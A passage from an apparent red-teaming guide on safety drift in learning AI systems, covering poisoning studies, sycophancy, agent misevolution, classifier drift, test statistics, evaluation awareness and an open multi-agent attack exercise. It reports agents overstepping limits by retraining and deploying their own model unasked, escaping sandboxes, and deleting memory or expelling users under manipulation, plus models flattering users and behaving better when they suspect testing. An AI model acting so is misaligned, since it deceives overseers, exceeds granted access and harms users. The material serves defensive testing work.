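A small amount of flawed data can produce such an effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, mixed flawed medical answers into ordinary training data and tested four models for dishonesty outside medicine. When flawed answers made up only 1% of the data, one model answered dishonestly about 30 percentage points more often than its original version, and another did so 24 points more often. Cutting the share from 50% to 1% reduced the damage only modestly. At the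 imagined company, two employees could supply 1% of the ratings, although a rating influences training less directly than a written answer does.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, explain the damage by looking at a single layer of a neural network. Let *W* be the layer's weights, *h* the signals that enter it, and *f* the function that turns *Wh* into the layer's output. Training moves the weights from a safe starting value *W*₀ by Δ*W*, and the signals from *h*₀ by Δ*h*. The output then changes by approximately

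*f*′(*W*₀*h*₀) ⊙ (*W*₀Δ*h* + Δ*W* *h*₀)

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The term *W*₀Δ*h* comes from the changed signals, and Δ*W* *h*₀ comes from the changed weights. Peng and colleagues conclude that a defence has to limit both. Theirs blocks weight changes that would alter a layer's output on harmful requests, and it also penalises changes in the internal features that accompany a refusal. On four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, it left fewer harmful answers than the other defences they tried, with little loss of accuracy on the new task.

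The argument is less general than it sounds, because the same request would always produce the same signals if no weight in the network changed. Defences that limit weight changes fail in practice because they leave some weights free or let small changes add up from layer to layer. The formula still shows that a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, so a red team can't just measure how far the weights have moved and must also test the model by asking it to do something harmful.

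### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

Ordinary feedback can weaken a released model's safe behaviour without any attacker. In the best-known case, an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

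OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the following month. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model did well in tests on prepared questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the results were favourable.

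The user trial was weak evidence of safety because it measured something close to what the new reward had trained the model to produce. People who enjoy flattery tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up and to prefer the flattering model in a trial. The missing test would have used questions to which the pleasing answer is wrong.

A simulation by Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained models on the answers that simulated users with biased views preferred, and the models became less honest, even though nobody had written deceptive training data. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so the effect could be weaker outside the laboratory.

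The office assistant learns from staff ratings every month, so the same could happen there. The red team could write requests in which an employee hopes for a particular answer, such as confirmation that a contract deadline has not passed when it has. The team would give every monthly checkpoint these requests, along with a neutral version of each that doesn't hint at the answer the employee wants. If the assistant answers the neutral versions correctly but gets the hopeful ones wrong more often each month, it is learning to tell employees what they want to hear.

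### Four routes to misevolution

Some agents use their own experience to improve themselves without waiting for a developer. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the word *misevolution* for self-improvement that causes unintended harm. They tested four routes to it: changes to the agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps the agent follows).

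To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had invented their own coding problems and then trained on their attempts to solve them. All of these models became less safe, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. They also tested the safety of two models with 7 billion weights every ten steps over 200 training steps, and found a clear downward trend. Unlike the test-time training study, this experiment shows damage accumulating. Training another copy on problems written by people would help show whether self-improvement caused the decline, or whether any long period of coding practice would have done the same.

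Another agent also became less cautious after training itself to operate a computer. It carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites that it had avoided.

Memory made agents less safe in two ways. In one experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from its past work over three rounds. With those strategies in view, it refused far fewer requests for harmful code than before. In the other, agents read past decisions and their ratings before handling a new request. Many repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it was plainly wrong for the new case. One medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing.

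To test changes to workflow, Shao and colleagues used a program that searches for arrangements of model calls that solve more coding problems. The best-performing arrangement generated three answers and selected one. The selection step favoured detailed answers, so for malicious code requests it tended to choose the most complete version.

The table gives the results for memory and workflow. Each repair was an added instruction. For memory, it told the agent to treat past experience as reference material and judge the new case independently. For workflow, it told the selection step to consider safety.

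| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of coding strategies | Harmful code requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of past ratings | Unsafe decisions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful code requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

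None of the repairs, including those to the weights, restored the original level of safety. In one model, an extra round of safety training after the self-training raised the share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting point. The baseline matters when interpreting the workflow result, because that agent was already fulfilling more than half of the harmful requests before it changed anything.

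A red team should count refusals and completed harms separately, as the coding-memory figures show. Refusals fell by 45 points but harmful successes rose by only 20, so in a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded. A more capable agent might succeed in some of those cases. The agent read extra text about coding only in the second test, and that text alone might have encouraged it to write code. A red team could test this by giving a comparison copy of the agent equally long notes about harmless coding conventions.

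Results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 test cases, an agent first built a tool for a routine task and could then reuse it in a situation where security mattered. Averaged over eight models, the second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and telephone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which someone might still use to identify a patient.

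Shao and colleagues also offered agents popular software projects in which they had hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused to adopt it in only 7.28% of 371 cases. Instructing the model to assess safety beforehand raised this rate to 69%. This experiment is closer to a test of attacks than of unaided learning, because someone has to plant the malicious code.

### Slow decline and sudden failure

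The training experiment and the memory experiments suggest different testing schedules. In the training experiment, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps, so tests at regular intervals would have revealed the trend. But in one simulation of a customer service agent with a growing memory, safety stayed steady for 50 rounds and had collapsed by round 60. Between those two tests, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and from then on treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

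This agent would have passed a test at round 50, ten rounds before it failed, and no earlier trend would have given a warning. When an agent learns through stored memory, a red team should therefore also test after particular kinds of event, such as an unusually high rating for an action that broke a rule. The team can create these events deliberately by having a simulated employee ask a test copy of the office assistant for an exception to the expenses policy, then praise it warmly for granting one. The team would then check whether the assistant offers the next employee an exception without being asked.

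### The 2026 replication

In version 1.5 of their report, published in February 2026, Liu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models. They work at the same laboratory as most of the original team, and some people worked on both studies, so the replication is not independent. They used 40 cases in four fields, each with a history of past actions and ratings. The table averages unsafe decisions across all 11 models.

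| Field | Without memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The effect appeared again and was very large in customer service. In the original study, no model made an unsafe decision without memory, but the newer models did so in nearly half of the sales cases, so memory added 33 points there rather than 81. A red team that tested only the agent with memory would have estimated the damage from memory in sales at more than twice its actual size.

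The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no unsafe decisions in any field, with or without memory. The warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe decisions from 100% to 0% in sales but left them at 100% in customer service. In two other models, unsafe sales decisions rose from 80% to 100% after the warning. Each percentage is based on about ten cases, so a 20-point change is only about two cases.

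Success on one channel was a poor predictor of success on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a perfect score in the memory tests, reached an unsafe outcome in 40% of the 25 tool-reuse cases and adopted the malicious code in 86% of the 371 software cases. Across all 11 models, the rates ranged from 24 to 56% for tool reuse and from 82 to 95% for malicious code. Liu and colleagues report that both rates were zero before they let the agents build and download tools. That baseline is not very informative, because an agent has to be able to store tools before it can reuse a bad one.

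The effect of a safety reminder also varied widely between models here. It reduced adoption of malicious code from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88% to 87% for Kimi K2. For tool reuse, it had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kimi K2's unsafe outcomes rose from 40% to 52%. A company that switches models can't assume that a warning which worked on the old one will work on the new one.

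### An example of learning that improved safety

Learning from experience does not always make an agent less safe. Liu and colleagues also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which lets an agent edit the file that describes its character and rules. The researchers then took the file that one agent had rewritten there, gave it to agents based on four models, and tested them with 30 prompt injections.

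None of the four models became easier to attack. The share of successful injections fell from 53% to 33% for the weakest model and from 23% to 13% for another. For the other two, it fell by one case out of 30.

The likely reason is what the agents had read. Of the 100 most popular posts on the network, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks, and the rewritten file reflected some of that caution. Agents that spent two days among posts about getting tasks done quickly might have changed in the other direction. Starting instructions also mattered, since agents that began with strict security rules seldom rewrote their files. A red team should therefore record both what a system read between two tests and how long it ran. Otherwise the team may credit the update rule with an improvement that came from what the system happened to read.

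### Agents that retrain their own model

In the cases so far, people had decided in advance that the system would learn, but Irregular, an AI security laboratory, found an agent that introduced learning on its own. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that the laboratory assigned a coding agent to maintain an AI application that kept giving wrong answers. The agent fine-tuned the underlying model instead of repairing the application's code, then deployed the new version. The agent ran on that same model, so it had also changed itself. Nobody had asked it to train or replace anything, although it had full control of the machine.

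Irregular had placed six pieces of fake data, including an access key and a home address, in material that ended up in the training set. The new model could reproduce three of them without access to the original files. In a second test, the laboratory trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a program to generate training examples that the model would not have produced directly, and training on those examples removed the refusal.

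The tests show that this can happen, but TechRadar doesn't report how often it did. The refusal was also artificial, since it concerned invented names, and the complaint about excessive refusals made removing it an obvious response. A refusal that protects people might be harder to remove. Even so, a maintenance agent with access to the weights can write to the retraining channel, and the first threat model for the office assistant omitted it, listing only employees and the people who prepare the data.

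A red team can test whether learning weakens safe behaviour by giving a maintenance agent an ordinary repair job. The agent gets a test copy of the application, a vague complaint from users, and the same permissions it has in real use. The copy contains a few unique fake secrets and a model trained to refuse a harmless request. Afterwards, the team checks whether the weights have changed, whether anyone approved the change, whether the model still refuses the request, and whether it can repeat the secrets. The team should then remove the agent's write access to the weights and run the job again, to see whether the agent looks for another way to change them.

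Models can now also edit weights more directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment by Fan, Liu and colleagues, in which a model with 27 billion weights altered some of them without a training run. The best edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began with the original weights, so, as with test-time training, the experiment doesn't show what a long series of such edits would do. The researchers recommend that a person approve every model produced this way.

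### When the safeguard stands still

Many systems have safeguards outside the main model. One design that takes little compute is a small classifier that uses the model's *embedding* of a text, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, to predict whether the text is harmful. Developers train the classifier on embeddings from one version of the model. If a later version represents the same text differently, the unchanged classifier receives embeddings it was not trained to classify.

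In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how such a classifier fails. They trained one to recognise toxic comments in a balanced set of 10,000, then altered the embeddings of the test comments by increasing amounts, controlled by a drift setting. They scored how well it ranked toxic comments above harmless ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The score began at 85 to 90% and dropped by less than 5% while the drift setting stayed below 0.01, but at 0.028 it was 49.75%.

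The classifier's average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, and in 72% of its mistakes it was more than 80% confident. A company that monitored only confidence might not notice that the safeguard had stopped working.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated the drift by adding mathematical disturbances to the embeddings, without updating any model. The main disturbance was much larger than they suggest. They describe a setting of 0.02 as a turn of about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds 0.02, on average, in each of 896 dimensions. The noise then has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, and is almost at right angles to the embedding. This turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, so it is not surprising that a simple classifier fails.

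They also report a similar collapse after shifting every embedding by the same small amount in the same direction. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should hardly affect how this type of classifier ranks the comments. They conclude that models trained to follow instructions are harder to safeguard, but the one they tested had 4 billion weights and the base model had only 0.6 billion, so the difference may be due to size. The study identifies a plausible failure that a company would find hard to notice, but it doesn't show how often real updates cause it.

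A red team can test its own system without simulating anything. It keeps the classifier fixed, runs the same labelled examples through the old and new models, and counts the harmful texts that the classifier misses with each. The labels are essential because the classifier's confidence can stay high while its accuracy collapses. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining the classifier with every model update. If the team does this, it should test the retrained classifier on labelled examples that were not used in training. A filter that checks only the finished text doesn't depend on the main model's embeddings, but it may still miss harmful answers if the new model phrases them differently.

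The team also puts the manager's request for the list of colleagues on sick leave to the January and June models, each with the filter on and with it off. If the January model supplies the list when the filter is off, only the filter was preventing disclosure in January. If the January model refuses with the filter off and the June model complies, the model has changed, and the team can then retrain copies of the January checkpoint with and without the suspicious ratings.

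## Telling a real change from noise

Suppose the team asks each checkpoint a thousand times for colleagues' sick-leave records. The January model discloses something in 4 attempts (0.4%) and the June model in 9 (0.9%). The rate has more than doubled, but the comparison rests on only 13 failures. If the two models were equally likely to disclose records, 13 failures would still split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4 about 27% of the time, so the team can't yet conclude that anything changed.

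To work out how many attempts would settle it, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two true rates and *n* the number of independent attempts on each checkpoint. The measured difference then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

√{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/*n*}

Researchers usually call a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance only 5% of the time. A true difference of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because the measured value falls below the true one as often as above it. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting half a percentage point equal to 2.8 standard errors gives

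*n* = 2.8² × (0.004 × 0.996 + 0.009 × 0.991)/0.005² ≈ 4,050

The team therefore needs about 4,050 attempts on each checkpoint, or about 6,700 for a 95% chance of detection. Large changes take far fewer attempts to detect. A rise from 0.4% to 2% takes about 720 on each checkpoint.

### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) also gives the figure of about 4,000, but adds that the real requirement is larger. Replies to different wordings of one question tend to agree, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated replies. In Kaplan's data, this agreement multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the requirement from 4,000 attempts to 12,000. The best-known test of emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so it provides eight independent observations,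 however many times researchers ask each one.

Kaplan's method, published in October 2026, borrows from how laboratories check a scale. They weigh the same object twice, try known weights, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan applied this to a model's *disposition*, meaning its stable tendencies, and tested three of them: whether the model turns down resources and access that its task doesn't need (self-interest), whether it accepts being stopped or modified (oversight), and whether it refuses harmful requests. Self-interest and oversight each have 30 questions in six wordings, for 180 prompts each. The 35 harmful requests have one wording each. A second language model, the classifier, labels each reply as aligned or not.

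The check starts by having every version of a model answer each prompt twice. Nothing changes between the two sets of answers, so any difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model, training and settings, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points on self-interest. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then induced drift of known strength to check whether the test could detect it. Two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, received extra training on 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones and kept the questions and the amount of training the same. The baseline was a copy trained only on correct answers. The test detected the change in Qwen when all the answers were harmful, as Qwen gave the aligned self-interest answer 84.5% of the time,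 compared with 96.6% for the baseline.

Each comparison pairs two versions' answers to the same prompt. An unusually difficult question affects both answers, so much of its effect cancels out. To calculate the confidence intervals, Kaplan drew whole questions at random 10,000 times, keeping each question's six wordings together so that six similar answers didn't count as six separate pieces of evidence.

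Some of the remaining noise comes from the classifier and some from the model under test. When the classifier scored the same 600 replies again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In the comparisons that Kaplan broke down, the classifier contributed 2 to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness contributed 73 to 96%. A team that wants more precision should therefore write more questions before it pays for a better classifier. The classifier's consistent errors matter less in a comparison than in a single measurement, because they affect both versions and mostly cancel out. But if a change appears only in behavior the classifier fails to detect, the comparison will miss it.

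The table shows the smallest shift, in percentage points, that the method would detect 80% of the time in representative comparisons.

| Model | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11–15 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 22–23 |
| Llama | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 20–21 |

Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. Detecting a 5-point shift in self-interest in Llama, or in Qwen with reasoning off, would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30. A test with only 35 harmful requests could easily miss a 10-point rise in compliance.

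When a comparison finds no significant change, Kaplan reports how large a change the data can't rule out. This bound is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. Training on 75% harmful answers moved Qwen's self-interest score by −1.2 points with reasoning on, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points. Training on 25% harmful answers moved it by −4.7 points with reasoning off, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither change is statistically significant, but the second interval includes declines of up to 9.2 points.

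Averaging across several tendencies can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, the combined score for seven tendencies fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18.

### A changed model with unchanged answers

Kaplan's main finding came from testing the same trained copies of Qwen with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model writes out its thinking before it answers.

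| Share of training answers that were harmful | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in aligned self-interest answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in aligned self-interest answers, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

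A team that tested only with reasoning on would have passed the copy trained on 75% harmful answers. With reasoning off, the same copy gave the aligned answer 30 points less often than the baseline. Measurements inside the network matched the reasoning-off results, as a signal associated with power-seeking had moved 71% of the way to its value in the copy trained on 100% harmful answers.

A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run on the 75% copy, the share of aligned answers fell by 21 points with no reasoning but by only 5 points after 256 tokens of it, even though Kaplan usually had to cut the reasoning off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but the effect was smaller and less certain. Kaplan also checked whether the model was planning something bad and then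 giving a respectable answer, and found this in fewer than 2% of replies.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training influence its answers again. Kaplan suggests training on the same answers with reasoning included, which would test the first explanation. Part of the effect occurs because reasoning pushes every version close to a perfect score, which limits how much the scores can differ, but that can't account for 30 points.

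For the office assistant, this means testing every new checkpoint with reasoning on and off and recording how much reasoning the model could do. If the provider later shortens the reasoning to save money, a change learned months earlier could appear in replies to employees without any new training. The team should also keep a record of replies that ran out of tokens. Kaplan's main experiments discarded such replies and generated new ones, which probably hid part of the drift, because the longest deliberations seemed to show more of it.

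The evidence comes from two small models with 8 to 9 billion weights, and only Qwen could reason. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately by training on two kinds of bad advice, one of them financial, so the results may not describe an attacker's gradual poisoning or a provider's routine update. Most doses were tested with only one training run. The results with reasoning on compare copies that ran on different servers, and an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers. A 30-point gap still doesn't look like noise, but nobody yet knows whether reasoning hides as much of the drift in a large model.

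### Requests that two versions treat differently

Opposite changes can cancel out in a failure rate. Suppose the June model refuses ten requests that the January model wrongly carried out, but carries out ten others that the January model refused. The failure rate stays the same, although 20 requests now have a different outcome. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposed framework for judging deployed language-model systems, offer a simple statistic that would reveal this:

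*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request drawn from ordinary use, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. *D* is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different types of outcome for the same request. The team estimates *D* by running the regression set through both versions and dividing the number of changed outcomes by the number of requests. If 20 outcomes out of 1,000 change, the estimate is 2%. A regression set full of old attacks doesn't resemble ordinary use, so the estimate describes only that set. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on fresh requests as well.

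The statistic *D* counts both improvements and new failures, so somebody has to read the changed cases to tell them apart. It also misses any change in content that leaves the type of outcome the same. If the January model pays a supplier's real account and the June model pays an attacker's, both have authorised a payment, so the request adds nothing to *D*. The team has to check the account number separately.

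The formula also assumes that each version always gives the same outcome for a given request, but language models vary from run to run. An unchanged model that refuses a request 90% of the time will give different outcomes in two runs 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), ran an unmodified model twice on 40 hard mathematics and programming problems and got the same result, success or failure, both times on only 31 of them. A red team should therefore run the old version twice and measure how often the outcomes differ, because only a higher rate of difference between the old and new versions points to a change.

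### What no failures in 300 tries can establish

When the team finds no failures, it can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tries all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. With no failures in 300 tries, the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.4% takes 750 tries without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. The 20 repeats in the schedule of 480 runs can rule out only rates above 14%.

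The tries have to be independent. If the 300 tries are ten attacks repeated 30 times each, and the repeats of an attack always turn out the same way, the team has only ten independent results and the limit rises to 26%. The tries also have to resemble the attacks the rate is meant to describe. An attacker who searches for a weak spot, rather than choosing attacks at random, may succeed far more often than 1% of the time.

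The bound applies only to the state the team tested, because the formula doesn't account for how much *p* could change at the next update. The assistant might pass 300 payment tests on Monday, save a false note about a supplier on Tuesday, and then use the wrong account nearly every time that supplier sends an invoice.

Pooling results across checkpoints doesn't solve this. Suppose the team runs 60 tries on each of five monthly checkpoints and none fail. The average failure rate across the five is then below about 1%, but the rate for any single month could still be close to 5%. The team can't bound the rate for the sixth checkpoint without testing it or having separate evidence about how much one update can change behaviour.

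### When a model recognises the test

More attempts reduce random error, but they don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model acts unsafely in 2% of the cases that it recognises as tests and in 10% of all others. If it recognises 30% of the tests, the measured rate is

0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.6%

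If a later version recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. The model would appear twice as safe, although its rate in real use would still be 10%. A model that became worse at recognising tests would seem to have become more dangerous.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the model. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. With so many scenarios, chance can't explain the drop. But Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. The improvement may be entirely real, and Help Net Security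 doesn't link it to this suspicion. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes OpenAI's latest system card, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of evaluation awareness. The equal scores could therefore hide a decline in alignment. Transformer quotes the outside evaluator Apollo Research, which found so much evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra that it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI later added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

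Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' stated awareness of being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. In Kaplan's experiments, drift was the same on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others. When 100 harmful medical exchanges came earlier in the conversation, Qwen mentioned on 75% of prompts that it was being tested, compared with 39% after harmless exchanges, but its self-interest score hardly changed.

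Anthropic had stronger evidence in 2025 that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour, because it could intervene inside the model. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with artificial scenarios. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained at least as well aligned as its predecessors. Its awareness of being tested had therefore inflated the measured improvement but did not account for all of it.

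A red team without access to the model's internals can still measure how well each checkpoint recognises tests, and report this as a separate result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides an open tool that measures both how well a model spots tests and how easy each test is to spot. Counting how often a model mentions a test is simpler, but it gives only a lower limit on awareness, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 doesn't always say when it is aware of a test. A single awareness rate can also mislead. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of framing a situation as a test affect behaviour differently, so evaluators should report them separately.

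For the office assistant, the team could mix its test requests with real ones that employees have agreed to share, and ask a separate model to guess which are which. If the guesses are mostly right, the test requests need rewriting. The team should also compare the January and June models on the same mixture. If the June model fails less often only on the obvious tests, it is more likely to have learned to recognize tests than to have become safer.

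### False alarms from frequent checks

Even with good questions and an unaware model, a team that tests often enough will find changes that aren't there. A 5% significance threshold produces a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. Suppose the team tests three tendencies every month for a year. If the 36 comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

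1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 84%

A team that ran one comparison on each of the 33 checkpoints produced in a week at Cursor's fastest pace would have an 82% chance of at least one false alarm that week.

The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 36 comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.14%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over the year below 5%. But detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.9% with the same 80% chance would then take about 8,400 attempts on each checkpoint instead of 4,050.

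Reusing one set of baseline results can also repeat a single error in every comparison. If the January model happened to do unusually well on the day of its test, every later version will look worse, and the team may mistake twelve similar alarms for independent evidence of a decline. The team can avoid this by restoring the January model from a saved checkpoint and testing it again alongside each new version.

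Checking the results before a test is finished also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the team checks for a significant difference after each tenth of the planned attempts and stops as soon as it finds one. With a 5% threshold at every check, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. It is lower for very rare failures, because the early batches contain too few of them to reach significance. A threshold of about 1.1% at each of the ten checks brings the overall chance back to 5%. For this to work, the team has to fix the number of checks in advance.

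A team can also keep the 5% threshold and repeat the comparison with fresh attempts after any alarm. Both runs will give a false alarm in only 0.25% of comparisons, so the chance of at least one over the year's 36 comparisons is about 9%. But a real change also has to be detected twice. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will do so only 64% of the time, so the second run should be larger than the first. New questions are better than the old ones because a result that stood out among many was probably helped by luck. Kaplan's preliminary run suggested an 18-point fall in self-interest, but the estimate was 12 points with a new set of questions.

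Missing a real change is usually worse than repeating a test, so the team should hold back a suspicious checkpoint until the second run finishes. A serious failure justifies action without a second run. If the June model sends one payment to an attacker's account, the team should trace the cause immediately, even though a single case can't show that the failure rate has risen since January.

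## Letting people attack a live system without a script

Repeating a test makes its result more precise, but it doesn't uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. The office red team could ask the assistant for sick-leave records ten thousand times and never learn that a stranger can persuade it to delete its own notes. People who write a scripted test decide in advance who talks to the system, which tools it has and what counts as a failure, so they mainly find failures they had already imagined.

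In an open exercise, testers get accounts, permission and a time limit, and try whatever they like. Several people with different rights talk to the system at once. Its tools have real side effects, which sometimes do more damage than the tester intended. The system also builds up a history that no test author wrote, and testers change tactics when something fails. The drawback is that no two attempts are alike, so an open exercise usually shows only that a failure can happen, not how often. Yang and colleagues could measure how often planted memories took effect because they repeated fixed tasks.

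### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise of this kind from February 2026. The researchers also published its chat logs. Six agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and a shell, which let it run commands on its machine. Each agent kept its memory and operating instructions in text files that it could edit, so an ordinary conversation could lead the agent to change both.

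Every agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, with no authority over it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, sometimes using them as ordinary users would and sometimes trying to break them. They found at least ten significant security breaches.

### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

One tester, who was not the owner of an agent called Ash, suggested to Ash that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the tester could still edit the document on the website that hosted it. The tester later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, then reminded Ash to read the constitution and act on it.

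Ash refused about half the reminders. After a refusal, the tester reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied with every instruction. On one holiday, Ash emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down. When the tester added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also sent the link to a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked, which gave the tester a possible route into that agent too.

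Ash's memory file contained only the link, so the tester could change the rules without changing the file. A red team comparing saved copies of the file would have found no difference. But the linked document was part of Ash's state, because it could change and it affected Ash's behaviour. A checkpoint should therefore include the text of any document that the agent's memory or instructions link to.

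### An impostor in a new channel

Another tester changed a Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the tester had already made suspicious requests, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The tester then opened a new private channel under the false name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation there and accepted the tester as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character, and the tester was able to rename Ash and reassign administrator access.

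Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. If the exercise had ended earlier, the report might have listed impersonation as an attack Ash could withstand. The successful attempt also exposed a gap in Ash's learning, because its suspicion of the tester in one channel had no effect in the next.

### Concessions that built on each other

Ash had published a post about its first week that named six researchers without their consent. One of them complained and said that each remedy Ash offered was inadequate. Ash removed the researchers' names from its memory, showed what it had deleted, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people. It refused to reveal its whole memory file, and it offered to delete the file but then refused. The episode ended when Ash's owner told it to stay.

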